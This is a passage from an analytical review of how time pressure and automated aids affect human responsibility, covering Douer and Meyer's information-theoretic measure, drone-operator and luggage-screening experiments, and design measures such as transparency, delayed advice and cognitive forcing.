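Because the model ignores time, a time limit can affect the score only by changing how well the person sees or how she uses the aid. The officer with the 90% aid makes both effects easy to follow. Working with nine seconds per bag and making the best use of the aid, she agrees with it on 93.8% of bags. Half of the bags hold a weapon and the aid is equally accurate on both kinds, so she searches half of all bags and H(X) is one bit. Whether or not there is a frame, the uncertainty about her choice is

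−0.938 log₂ 0.938 − 0.062 log₂ 0.062 = 0.087 + 0.249 = 0.34 bits.

With nine seconds per bag, her responsibility is 0.34/1 = 0.34. With four and a half seconds, she agrees with the aid on 96.9% of bags, and the same calculation gives 0.044 + 0.155 = 0.20. Halving her time therefore reduces her responsibility by about two-fifths, although her duties and authority are the same. The score is not the share of bags she decides for herself, since she overrides the aid on only 6.2% of them at nine seconds.

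These values are theoretical. If she moved her lines only half as far as she should, as participants did in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, she would agree with the aid on 87.8% and 89.1% of bags, and her scores would be 0.54 and 0.50. An experiment with people might then find that time makes hardly any difference to measured responsibility.

### A high score for guessing

If the belt runs so fast that the officer sees nothing and presses keys at random, her choices are independent of the aid. H(X|Y) then equals H(X), and her responsibility is 1, the highest possible score, even though she contributes only noise. Douer and Meyer do not raise this objection, but it follows from their formula. It applies to measured responsibility, which comes from what people actually do, but not to the theoretical values, because an ideal officer who saw nothing would copy the aid and score 0.

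The remedy is to bring in the true state of the bag, T. We can then ask how much her choice tells us about the bag that the aid's output didn't already tell us:

H(T|Y) − H(T|X,Y).

The first term is the uncertainty about the bag after the aid's verdict, which is 0.47 bits for an aid that is right 90% of the time. The second term is the uncertainty left when we also know the officer's choice. For the officer with nine seconds, it is 0.35 bits, so she adds 0.12 bits of information about the bag.

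| Officer | Agrees with the aid | Responsibility | Information she adds about the bag | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best use of the aid, 9 seconds | 93.8% | 0.34 | 0.12 bits | 93.0% |
| Best use of the aid, 4.5 seconds | 96.9% | 0.20 | 0.04 bits | 90.9% |
| Copies the aid, but presses a random key on one bag in five | 90% | 0.47 | 0 | 82% |
| Ignores the aid and never makes a mistake | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 bits | 100% |
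| Presses a random key on every bag | 50% | 1 | 0 | 50% |

Someone who carelessly copies the aid gets the same responsibility score as a perfect judge. The perfect judge scores well below 1 because her choices and the aid's output both track the truth, so the output predicts her choices even though she never looks at it. Her score is also an exception to Douer and Meyer's proof that responsibility approaches 1 when the person's d′ is far higher than the aid's. The proof holds if the aid is almost useless, but not if the aid is good and the person is nearly perfect.

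Time pressure can thus raise or lower the responsibility score. An officer who ignores the aid scores 0.77 with nine seconds and 0.87 with four and a half, because she makes more mistakes when she has less time and so agrees with the aid less often. If hurried people scored higher in an experiment, they might be using their own judgement more or just answering more erratically. Measuring the information they added about the true state would distinguish these explanations. In the table, halving the ideal officer's time reduces that information by about two-thirds, a steeper fall than in her responsibility.

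### Missed deadlines and mixed conditions

The model assumes that the whole system is stationary, so the probabilities do not change over time. Varying time pressure breaks this assumption. Suppose the officer copies the aid whenever the belt runs fast, which gives a score of 0, and ignores it whenever the belt runs slowly, which gives 0.77. If half of the bags come at each speed, her pooled score is 0.51, which does not describe her behaviour at either speed. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score at different times when behaviour changes. For time pressure, this would mean calculating a separate score for each time limit.

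Missed deadlines cause another problem because the model, in its general form, measures uncertainty about the outcome, which is the same as the person's choice only if that choice always takes effect. Douer and Meyer find that an operator who must approve each action can have the same responsibility as one who can only veto it, but they note that this result neglects time.

Suppose the officer runs out of time on 20% of bags, whether or not there is a frame, and handles the others as she would with nine seconds. If the belt follows the aid's recommendation for the undecided bags, the outcome matches the aid 95% of the time and her score is about 0.28. If the belt sends all undecided bags to the search table, her score is 0.56. Her decisions are the same in both cases, but the score doubles because the formula attributes to her everything about the outcome that the aid's output doesn't determine,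 including the effect of the rule for undecided bags. An investigator would have to separate the bags she decided from those on which she ran out of time.

### Information per second

Douer and Meyer's proposed extension to information rates would depend on channel capacity, the highest rate at which a person can take in information and act on it reliably. They give no formula for the extension, and *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) still lists it as future work.

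The Hick–Hyman law shows what such a formula might look like. In the early 1950s, the psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman found that the time people take to choose a response rises linearly with the entropy of the signals:

T = a + b × H.

Here a is the time for seeing the signal and making the movement, and b is the additional time for each bit. Suppose the officer sends each bag to one of eight tables, all used equally often, so that each choice takes three bits. If a is half a second and b is half a second per bit, she needs two seconds. With only one and a half, she can deal with two bits, and the third has to come from the aid or from guesswork, so her informed share of the decision is at most 2/3. With one second the limit is 1/3, and with half a second it is zero. If the aid first narrows the choice to two tables, she needs only one second, but her share is then at most 1/3 however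 much time she has. These figures are invented and assume that she takes in information at a steady rate.

The law describes choices between clear signals with practised responses, so it would fit X-ray screening badly. A yes-or-no decision involves at most one bit of information, but participants in the mouse-over luggage experiment spent several seconds on each bag, nearly all of it looking for evidence. Researchers would therefore have to measure the rate in the task itself.

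They would also have to choose whether to score each decision or each hour of work. If bags arrive without a gap, the officer sees 400 an hour at nine seconds each and 800 at four and a half. The part of her choices that the aid doesn't determine rises from 134 bits an hour at the slower pace to 158 at the faster one, so by this measure she contributes more when hurried. But the information she adds about the bags falls from 48 bits an hour to 33. Including the true state would therefore matter even more for a measure based on rates than it does for the present one.

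To fit such a model, an experimenter would need each person's decisions with and without the aid at several time limits, and a record of the aid's output, the choice, the true state, the latency and any missed deadline. The officer's theoretical scores at the two limits differ by only 0.14. With 100 aided bags at each limit, an individual score has a standard error of about 0.09, which is too large to measure that difference reliably in one person. Averages over a few dozen people would be precise enough.

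### Judging a single past decision

An average doesn't show how responsible a person was for a single decision. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one trader's unauthorised deals, and its chief executive and the co-heads of its equities business resigned after the bank was found to have ignored a warning from its systems. Douer and Meyer ask whether such resignations are always justified, since fraud-detection systems raise many false alarms. They propose two measures of responsibility for a single event.

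One measure of responsibility is the person's share in the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of the probability that something is wrong, based on the aid alone, on what the person saw alone, and on both together. In Douer and Meyer's example, a system's alarm alone makes the probability of a real problem 72%, and the person's own observation alone makes it 1%. Combined correctly, they give 8%. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, is 0.16 between the combined estimate and the person's, and 0.58 between the combined estimate and the system's. The person's share is the distance from the system's estimate divided by the sum of the two distances, which is 79%.

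The other measure, "reasonability", concerns the action. It is e raised to the power of the chosen action's expected payoff minus the best action's. The best action scores 1 and much worse ones score close to 0. In the example, ignoring the alarm was worth 7.6 points on average and acting on it −8.4, so ignoring it scores 1 and acting on it practically 0. Ignoring the alarm was still reasonable even though there turned out to be a real problem, which had an 8% chance of happening.

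This score depends on the unit the investigator uses to count payoffs. If one point in the example were a penny and we counted in pounds, the difference of 16 would become 0.16, and acting on the alarm would score 0.85. The formula does not specify which unit to use, although Douer and Meyer intend it to help in judging real incidents.

Both measures use the information the person had "at the decision moment". The investigator needs to know what the person saw, how often the aid makes each kind of mistake, and how common real problems are. The information-share measure also assumes that the person combined everything correctly. Neither measure includes how long the person had, but time can affect both through the sensitivity the investigator assumes.

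Suppose the 90% aid put a red frame on a bag and the officer let it through because it looked harmless to her by one and a half standard deviations. If she had nine seconds and a d′ of 2.0, the combined probability of a weapon was 31%, and letting the bag through was the better choice if both kinds of mistake were equally serious. If she had four and a half seconds and a d′ of 1.41, the same impression was weaker evidence, and the probability was 52%. The two choices were then about equally good, and her share in the information drops from 0.64 to 0.49. An investigator who tested her at leisure and used the higher d′ would credit her with better evidence than she could have had in that time.

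It may also be unclear what she knew. A knife in the corner of the image was on her screen when she decided, but if she had no time to look there, it did not affect her choice. Assuming she knew everything on the screen would make her look careless for missing it. But if the investigator counts only what she had looked at, she would be excused even if she had stopped after one second with eight seconds left. To account for stopping early, the investigator would have to treat "keep looking" as a third action, with its own expected payoff and risk of acting too late.

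## Do people feel less responsible when they had less time?

A shorter time limit can lower the officer's score in Douer and Meyer's model without changing how responsible she feels. A research group in Belgium has tested that feeling most directly, and its participants rated their responsibility slightly lower after hurried decisions. Experiments on automation, restricted choices and shared decisions suggest possible reasons, although they did not compare longer and shorter time limits.

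### Drone strikes in 15 or 4 seconds

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Adriana Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone operators. Each scenario described the enemies present and the risks to civilians, allies and infrastructure, and participants pressed a button to attack or hold back. Some scenarios clearly called for an attack and others clearly ruled one out. In the rest, which the researchers called moral, attacking would kill enemies but probably harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could put allied troops at risk.

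Each participant worked under both time limits, with and without an AI. The AI gave its recommendation after participants had gone through the details but before they decided. If time ran out, the next trial began. After each decision, participants saw a picture of a good or bad outcome and marked how responsible they felt for their decision, from −100 ("not at all responsible") to 100 ("fully responsible").

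| Comparison | Average ratings | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds and 4 seconds | 73.26 and 70.82 | 2.44 | .01 |
| Without AI and with AI | 75.22 and 69.11 | 6.11 | .002 |
| 15 and 4 seconds, moral scenarios only | 73.82 and 70.28 | 3.54 | – |

The time limit had a larger effect in the moral scenarios than in the others (p = .02). If each kind of scenario counts equally in the averages, the drop was about 1.9 points in the clear-cut scenarios and less than two points larger in the moral ones.

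The difference between the time limits is about 1% of the length of the scale. Judging from the test result, the true difference is plausibly between 0.6 and 4.3 points. If people's individual changes followed a normal curve, about two in three felt less responsible under the shorter limit, so the effect was fairly consistent across people but very small. Even with four seconds, participants rated themselves much closer to "fully responsible" than to the middle of the scale.

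Salatino and colleagues suggest that the result fits the idea that time pressure leads people to rely too much on automation. But they did not report how often participants agreed with the AI, so the ratings can't show whether hurried people relied on it more. The only effect on decisions they report is from the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 95.8% of the scenarios that called for it, 1.8% of those that ruled it out, and 60.3% of the moral ones.

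Participants saw the outcome before they rated their own responsibility, which could distort the comparison between time limits. For example, people might give an average rating of 78 after a good outcome and 58 after a bad one, whatever the time limit. If 24% of outcomes were bad with 15 seconds and 36% with four, the overall averages would be 73.2 and 70.8, almost exactly the reported figures, even though in this example hurrying doesn't itself make anyone feel less responsible. Participants made few mistakes in the clear-cut scenarios, so haste can't have caused that many extra bad outcomes there, but it might have in the moral scenarios, where the drop in ratings was largest. Separate ratings for good and bad outcomes would show whether this explains the drop, but the researchers don't report them.

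They also don't say how many decisions participants missed. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, an earlier drone experiment with simpler scenarios, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) found that people given 15 seconds took 4.62 seconds on average to make moral decisions. If decisions took as long in the later experiment, the four-second limit cut off many of them, and the hurried ratings come only from decisions people could make quickly. These may have been the ones they felt surest about or the ones they thought about least, so it is hard to say whether this would raise or lower the average rating. The researchers also don't describe the order in which people worked through the conditions, which could affect the ratings.

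The degrees of freedom in the tests imply that the analysis of responsibility included 34 of the 36 participants and the analysis of attacks only 28. The paper doesn't explain who was left out or why. With an effect this small, a few unusual participants could change the result.

The academy's publication records also list the paper under another title, *The Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). Both entries describe the same experiment, so they should count as one study.

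### When the AI's advice was wrong

In the preprint *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers again played drone operators, with and without an AI and under high or low time pressure. This time the AI's advice was sometimes obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to make a wrong or morally questionable choice when the AI recommended it. Time pressure did not make this more likely, and it did not significantly change their moral decisions or increase their reliance on the AI.

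Participants felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, especially under high time pressure, but their sense of responsibility seemed to recover when the AI made a mistake. The preprint's conclusion is therefore more cautious than the 2025 paper's: time pressure alone may not predict either over-reliance or a weaker sense of moral responsibility.

The recovery could have two explanations. A participant who notices that the advice is absurd and overrides it has made the decision herself, so she has good reason to feel responsible. A participant who follows the advice and then sees a bad outcome may blame herself for not checking. The abstract doesn't separate the two. If most of the recovery came from people who overrode the AI, we can learn little from it about how people feel after they have been misled, which is when the question of responsibility usually arises.

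The two papers may not be independent. Both involve military cadets and officers in the same role, and the preprint's supplementary materials describe 15 scenarios of each of the same three types, the number the 2025 paper used in each block. The 2025 paper doesn't mention wrong advice, so the preprint could report a new experiment or the same sessions in more detail. Neither the abstract nor the supplement gives a number of participants that would help to decide. Until someone shows that the samples are separate, it is safer to treat the two papers as one body of evidence.

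The supplement also says that the researchers chose the scenarios in two steps. Five officers judged 55 of 128 situations morally demanding. Five others then said whether they would attack in each of the 55, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one would. This second group chose to attack only 20% of the time. If the 2025 paper used the same scenarios, its participants attacked about three times as often as these officers would have, so senior officers might not have found all of the dilemmas as evenly balanced as the participants did.

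### Three routes from time to felt responsibility

Having less time could make people feel less responsible by leaving them fewer real options, making them rely more on an aid, or giving them an excuse. These explanations predict different results when experimenters vary the time limit with and without an aid.

| Route | Without an aid | With an aid | When the effect should be largest |
|---|---|---|---|
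| Fewer real options | Lower ratings if only one action still fits | The same | When actions take long to carry out |
| More reliance | No change | Lower ratings | When people follow the aid most |
| An available excuse | Lower ratings | Lower ratings, perhaps by less | After bad outcomes, and when someone else set the limit |

More than one of these could operate at once. Having little time might be a weaker excuse when there is an aid, because the person can already blame the aid and a second excuse may add little.

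### Fewer real options

If the driver in the earlier example of the stationary lorry gets her warning only 3.4 seconds before the crash, she has time to brake but not to change lanes. On this account she should feel less responsible for a crash than if she had had time for either, even if no aid tells her what to do.

*Don't blame me* tested how removing options affects judgements of responsibility. Its 274 online participants watched ten videos from a delivery drone. In each, an alarm signalled a critical situation, and ten seconds later the video stopped and showed six possible actions. One group could choose any of the six. For the other groups, a simulated AI had greyed out some actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Everyone had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. After the last video, participants rated how morally responsible the overseer, the system and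 its developer were.

People left with a single action felt less responsible than everyone else. The number of available actions accounts for about 36% of the variation in the ranked ratings (the test statistic, 98.87, divided by one less than the number of participants), a large effect. But people with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, so felt responsibility seems to depend mainly on having some choice.

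The researchers designed the last flight so that every action led to a crash, yet people with six actions to choose from felt more responsible than people with only one. The difference came from appearing to have a choice. This would explain why the time limit in the Belgian experiment, which left both buttons working, had little effect on how responsible people felt.

Other feelings of control may differ less sharply between having one possible action and having two. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reviews an experiment in which people's sense of agency, the feeling of causing things through one's own actions, was strongest when they had the most alternatives, weaker with fewer and weakest with only one. It also describes research in which people felt less agency when someone ordered them to act than when they chose freely. A commander who sets a deadline and expects a particular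 answer may therefore reduce people's sense of agency by leaving them fewer alternatives and making their choice less free.

*Don't blame me* is inconsistent about whether the groups judged the AI differently. The abstract states that judgements about the AI and its developer did not change between the groups, but the results report that ratings of the AI differed between people with one action and people with six. The number of actions accounts for only about 4% of the variation in those ratings, so participants did not simply move the blame they no longer accepted onto the AI.

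All the groups had seven seconds, so the experiment shows the effect of removing options but not of removing time. An experimenter could test directly whether having less time reduces felt responsibility by removing options, by lengthening the time an action takes until it no longer fits the time budget. If felt responsibility falls only once the last alternative has gone, lost options would explain the fall, but if it falls steadily as time shrinks, something else must be involved.

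### More reliance on the aid

If hurried people rely more on an aid, they contribute less to the decision, and they may notice this and feel less responsible. In Douer and Meyer's inspection task, participants' ratings of their own responsibility followed their measured contribution quite closely. If time pressure affects feelings of responsibility only in this way, a time limit should make no difference to people who decide alone.

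If the whole 2.44-point drop in the 2025 drone experiment came from the trials with the AI, ratings on those trials must have fallen by 4.9 points. Salatino and colleagues report effects of time and of the AI but no interaction between the two, though with 34 people they could have missed one. The preprint's abstract suggests that there was an interaction, since it says responsibility fell with the AI "especially under high time pressure", but it also says that time pressure did not increase reliance. If both statements are right, extra reliance can't explain why hurried people felt less responsible when working with the AI.

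The group's earlier experiment also suggests that an aid can reduce felt responsibility without changing decisions much. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, 31 cadets saw a radar display. If they held back when an enemy was present, five allies would die. If they attacked, 10, 20 or 30 allies near the enemy might die, with a probability between 10% and 50% that depended on distance. At a risk of 20%, for example, attacking led to fewer expected deaths than holding back if 20 allies were near the enemy (four), but more if 30 were (six). The cadets worked with three kinds of assistance, and after each block they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, on the same scale from −100 to 100.

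| Assistance | Felt responsibility | Choices with the lowest expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| Basic display of distances | 84.13 | 94.1% |
| Basic display and a scale showing the risk to allies | 71.72 | 92.6% |
| Basic display and a yes-or-no recommendation | 58.62 | 95.8% |

The recommendation lowered felt responsibility by 25.5 points, about ten times the difference in ratings between the 15-second and four-second conditions in the later experiment. But participants' choices were nearly the same with and without it, and overall they decided no faster. The scale, which recommended nothing, still lowered the ratings by 12 points. The aid changed what people did very little, so that change can't explain the fall in ratings. People may have taken from the aid the same answers they would otherwise have worked out themselves.

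The AI lowered ratings by only six points in the later experiment. One likely reason is that the later participants rated each decision separately, while the earlier participants gave one rating for a whole block. People may think mainly about their own action when they have just pressed the button, but mainly about the AI's recommendations when they look back over 45 trials.

These ratings also depend on what people think they ought to say. Cadets learn that officers answer for their decisions, so some may be unwilling to rate their own responsibility as low. Researchers therefore sometimes use an indirect measure called intentional binding. People who act deliberately tend to perceive the action and its effect as closer together in time than they are, so experimenters ask them to estimate the interval. A shorter estimate indicates a stronger sense of agency.

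Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this measure with people supervising a simulated aircraft. When an alarm warned of a conflict with another aircraft, participants chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel, pressed a button to engage it and then learned whether it had worked. The experiment compared four levels of automation, which differed in how much of this the autopilot did. According to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, which reviews the experiment, participants gave gradually longer estimates of the time between the button press and the feedback as the autopilot did more. Berberian and colleagues also found that binding was related to participants' judgements of how much control they had.

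In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, assistance lowered the ratings considerably but had no significant effect on binding (p = .495). Salatino and colleagues point to earlier findings that the two measures can diverge. The difference between the tasks may also matter, because Berberian's autopilot took over parts of the action, while the cadets always pressed the key themselves and pressed it again to confirm. Binding may depend more on who carries out the action, and ratings more on who worked out what to do. If so, a tight time limit that leads designers to automate the action as well as the advice might reduce both.

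Binding would be an awkward measure for experiments on time pressure, however, because it relies on people's estimates of short intervals, which hurry could distort directly. Other circumstances can distort them too. In a conference abstract by Ueda, *Social modulation of sense of responsibility and subjective time experience*, participants traced circles with a cursor that the computer either corrected or delayed. When they worked alongside another person, the delay made time seem shorter. Their ratings of responsibility depended on whether the other person was using the same system, although the other person's presence did not affect how much control they felt. Reported intervals and ratings of responsibility therefore cannot be read as direct measures of control.

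### An available excuse

People generally want to think of themselves as fair and careful. When a decision turns out badly, they can protect that view by pointing to the circumstances. A four-second time limit would be a good excuse, particularly if somebody else set it. Time pressure could therefore make people feel less responsible even if they had no automated aid and acted just as they would have with more time.

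Economists have studied excuses mostly through shared decisions. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, review an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang in which 26% of people deciding alone chose a selfish option. When people decided in pairs, and the selfish outcome happened only if both chose it, 65% chose it. A person in a pair can tell herself that her partner is also to blame, or could have prevented the outcome.

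Kirchkamp and Strobel tested whether a machine can take the place of the second person in a shared decision. In their experiment, 399 participants, most of them students, played a game in which a decider chose between giving everyone five units of money and keeping six while a passive recipient got one. Some deciders chose alone, some with another person, and some with a computer that made each choice as often as people had in an earlier session. With a partner, the unequal split happened only if both chose it. Deciders rated their responsibility for the outcome from 0 to 100 before they learned the result.

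The researchers expected people to share responsibility less readily with a computer than with another person, because a computer has no free will and can't suffer blame. People who decided with a computer rated their responsibility for the outcome 2.35 points lower than people who decided with another person, with a plausible range from 8.9 points lower to 4.2 points higher. Feelings of guilt did not differ significantly either. The abstract reports the responsibility result as no effect, but this refers only to the difference between computer and human partners. People who decided alone felt 14 points more responsible than those who decided with a person, and about 16 points more than those who decided with a computer.

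The one measure that differed was responsibility for the partner's payment, which people rated 18.7 points higher when a computer decided on the partner's behalf. This is reasonable, since that partner was a person who got the money but had no say.

If sharing a decision with a machine, which can't be blamed, reduces people's sense of responsibility as much as sharing it with a human partner, having little time might reduce it somewhat too. But the lower ratings in this experiment may be accurate rather than an excuse. Choosing the selfish option guarantees that outcome for a person acting alone but only makes it possible for a person in a pair. Because the rules of the game gave people in pairs less real influence, the researchers can't tell whether the lower ratings reflect honest judgement or self-protection.

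The Belgian results partly fit this explanation. An excuse is most useful when a decision is morally hard, and the time limit lowered responsibility ratings most in the moral scenarios. An excuse should also lower ratings with or without an AI, and Salatino and colleagues reported no interaction between the time limit and the presence of an AI. The preprint's result for wrong advice fits less well. Bad advice from an AI should give people a stronger excuse and so lower their ratings, but ratings recovered when the AI erred.

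People don't always shift blame to a machine. Kirchkamp and Strobel cite research by Moon and Nass in which people who felt dissimilar to a computer tended to blame it for failures and take the credit for successes, while people who felt similar to it did the reverse. An experimenter testing whether people make excuses would need to compare each person's reactions to good and bad outcomes, because averaging them could hide opposite reactions.

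An experimenter could separate the effect of having an excuse from the effects of losing options and relying on the aid. Half of the participants would choose their own time limits, and the other half would be assigned the same limits, so that each person who chose four seconds has a partner who was given four. Both would have the same time to look and the same options, and should rely on the aid to the same degree, but only the partner with the assigned limit could blame someone else for it. If that partner feels less responsible than the one who chose, especially after a bad outcome, the difference is due to the excuse.

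To test the reliance route, the X-ray experiment proposed earlier in connection with time limits would also need to collect ratings after unaided decisions. The current design collects them only after decisions with the aid.

### Ratings made at once and judgements made later

The sizes of these effects are easier to compare as shares of the scale, although the questions and tasks differ.

| Comparison | Drop in felt responsibility | Share of the scale |
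|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds instead of 15 | 2.4 of 200 points | 1% |
| AI advice instead of none, rated after each decision | 6.1 of 200 points | 3% |
| Recommendation instead of basic display, rated after each block | 25.5 of 200 points | 13% |
| Sharing a decision with a person instead of deciding alone | 14.1 of 100 points | 14% |

In these experiments, what people had beside them when they decided mattered far more than the time limit. But the experiments tested only two limits, four seconds and 15 seconds, on people pressing one of two buttons in a simulation. The participants came from a single academy and had an average age of 26. A nurse or an air traffic controller who works under deadlines every day may see a short limit as a normal part of the job and therefore no excuse, or may have seen enough accidents to take it very seriously.

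Participants also rated their responsibility moments after deciding, while they still knew how rushed they had been. In an inquiry, people answer the same question weeks later. By then, an officer who let a knife through may remember the knife much better than the queue and feel more responsible than she did at the time. Or she may have gone over the shortage of time so often that she blames it for the whole mistake. Salatino and colleagues' experiments can't show which is more likely. Researchers could find out by asking participants again after a week and reminding half of them how many seconds they had.

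## What helps when more time cannot be given?

An airport with a long queue won't slow the belt to let its officers study each bag, but it can change what the aid shows them, when the advice appears and how they divide their time among the bags. Researchers have tested all of these changes, though often without a strict time limit. Anything an officer has to read, wait for or click on takes up some of the time available, so a measure that works at a comfortable pace may fail under time pressure. The experiments measured accuracy, reliance and sometimes workload or trust, so they don't show whether any of the changes would affect how responsible people feel.

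### Showing the aid's reasons

A red frame shows an officer where to look but not why. A more "transparent" aid might add that the shape is dense, pointed and 14 centimetres long. Researchers often sort such information into levels: what the aid proposes, the reasons for it, and the likely result of following it. An officer who sees the reasons may only have to check them instead of working everything out herself, but she has more to read.

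Tatasciore and Loft tested whether a more transparent aid reduces the effects of time pressure. Participants managed a group of uninhabited vehicles and had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the vehicle an aid recommended for each mission. With 12 seconds, they used the aid less accurately and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency improved accuracy and raised trust in the aid, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter limit.

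A measure can improve decisions made under time pressure without reducing the effect of that pressure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people with a plain display are right on 80% of missions when they have 25 seconds and 70% when they have 12, and that a transparent display raises these figures to 86% and 76%. The transparent display improves accuracy by six points at both limits, but accuracy is still ten points lower at the shorter one. Tatasciore and Loft infer that time pressure can affect how people process the extra information. This pattern would not support that inference, because the benefit of the information is the same at both limits.

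Most earlier studies found that making an automated aid more transparent shortened decisions or left their length unchanged, according to the review in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Transparency also usually improved accuracy, though some studies found no benefit or a bias towards agreeing with the aid. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the aid's recommendation from the information behind it. Participants decided faster and more accurately with a recommendation, and the extra information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. Removing the recommendation to make people think for themselves may therefore make decisions slower and less accurate.

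Transparency may save time partly because people check less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could verify the aid's advice with a calculator, at a financial cost. They normally took longer over high-risk decisions, but transparency removed this difference. It also made them verify less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. This trade-off suits someone in a hurry, provided the displayed reasons are right. If the aid is wrong about the situation, its reasons may still look sound, and only an independent check would expose the mistake.

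An aid can also display how likely its advice is to be right. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) found no overall benefit from this. Participants did pay attention to the figure, taking longer and rejecting wrong advice more often when the aid's confidence was low. They probably rejected more correct advice too, since overall results did not improve. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found that letting people choose how much information to see did not help either.

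Written explanations look least suitable for short deadlines. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, with 320 participants, people who read a language model's explanation followed its predictions more often, whether right or wrong, and were no more accurate than people who saw only the prediction. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive texts also slowed people's responses, not counting the time they spent reading the text as it appeared.

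### Making people think before they follow the advice

In hospitals, a checklist or a compulsory pause can interrupt a doctor's quick first diagnosis. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with an AI adviser. The 199 people in the analysis looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. The adviser, a simulated AI, recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

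Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, answer once before seeing them, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. These three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines their results for how well participants found the ingredient to replace.

| | Advice at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
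|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct on all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the 19-point gain on those meals should by itself have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points, but it rose by only one. From the figures in the table, accuracy on the other meals must have fallen from about 72% to 67%, which suggests that people also rejected more correct advice. Even with a forcing design, people did far worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The forcing designs improved the final choice of substitute more for participants who enjoy effortful thinking than for the others.

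Participants in this experiment had no deadline. They spent an average of 15 minutes on 26 meals and the accompanying questionnaires, which is less than 35 seconds per meal. A 30-second wait is nearly as long. A click takes about a second, so the button would be the better choice for hurried work if it worked as well as the wait. The experiment found no significant difference between the two, but this is weak evidence that they work equally well, because each person saw only three wrong suggestions with each design.

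People may use a wait productively. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, varied how quickly an algorithm gave advice on simple visual judgements. When it was slower, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they had often spent the wait thinking about the task and comparing their own way of estimating with the algorithm's. But slowness can also make people trust an algorithm less. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (2020) attributes this to people's belief that prediction is hard for a person, so a slow answer suggests care, but easy for an algorithm, so a delay doesn't suggest a better answer.

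When the deadline is fixed, the effect of delaying the advice depends on what the person does while waiting. If the officer has nine seconds and the frame appears after six, she can search the bag for those six seconds and loses no time by waiting. But if she needs four seconds to consider the frame and change her mind, the advice comes too late. Requiring a first answer before showing the advice carries the same risk, since Cao and colleagues found that people followed the AI less when they had less time for the final decision. A delay that prevents over-reliance at a comfortable pace could therefore produce under-reliance when time is short. The luggage experiments are more encouraging, since advice that came after the search protected people from the effects of a shorter time limit.

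### Fitting the form of advice to the time and the person

Swaroop and colleagues compared early and late advice, with and without on-screen timers. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, and participants had to find the medicine that used the most symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one, worth half a point, 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

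The table shows results from their second experiment, in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either always with timers or always without. Each cell gives the result without timers first, then with timers.

| Advice | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66%, 51% | 86, 44 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | 77%, 74% | 76, 41 | 41%, 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 79%, 76% | 79, 55 | 36%, 44% |
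| A random mix of the other three | 73%, 73% | 76, 54 | 50%, 44% |

Without timers, it made little difference whether people saw the advice from the start or only after giving a first answer. With timers, people who saw it from the start were significantly faster and followed significantly more bad advice, though scores were similar. Asking for a first answer therefore reduced over-reliance when people were hurried, but added 14 seconds per puzzle. The timers only recommended a pace, so anyone who needed the extra seconds could take them.

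Whether late advice is worth the extra 14 seconds depends on how much harm mistakes do. At the speeds in the table, someone with early advice would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, earning 21.7 points and losing 7.6. Someone with late advice would treat about 22, earning 16.6 points and losing 5.2. Early advice is better unless a lost point does more than about twice as much harm as an earned point does good. In an emergency room, where a wrong drug can kill, late advice could easily be the better choice. But this calculation ignores the patients still in the queue, who can also die.

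People differed a good deal in how they used the same advice. Swaroop and colleagues ranked participants by how often they accepted bad recommendations and split them into two equal groups. The group that accepted fewer scored higher than either the AI alone or people without advice, while the group that accepted more did no better than the AI when they had timers. The sorting itself produces part of this difference, since accepting bad advice lowers the score. The researchers therefore also sorted people by their first ten minutes and compared their scores in the last ten, and found much the same result. Personality questionnaires only weakly predicted which group people fell into.

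In the mixed condition with timers, the over-relying group scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. The other group did about equally well either way and was faster when the advice came first. Swaroop and colleagues suggest showing late advice only to people who over-rely, and only on hard problems. They did not test such a system, and the evidence for it is limited. The over-relying half of that condition would have had about 23 people. At 54 seconds a puzzle, each would have seen about 22 puzzles, with late advice on only three or four hard ones.

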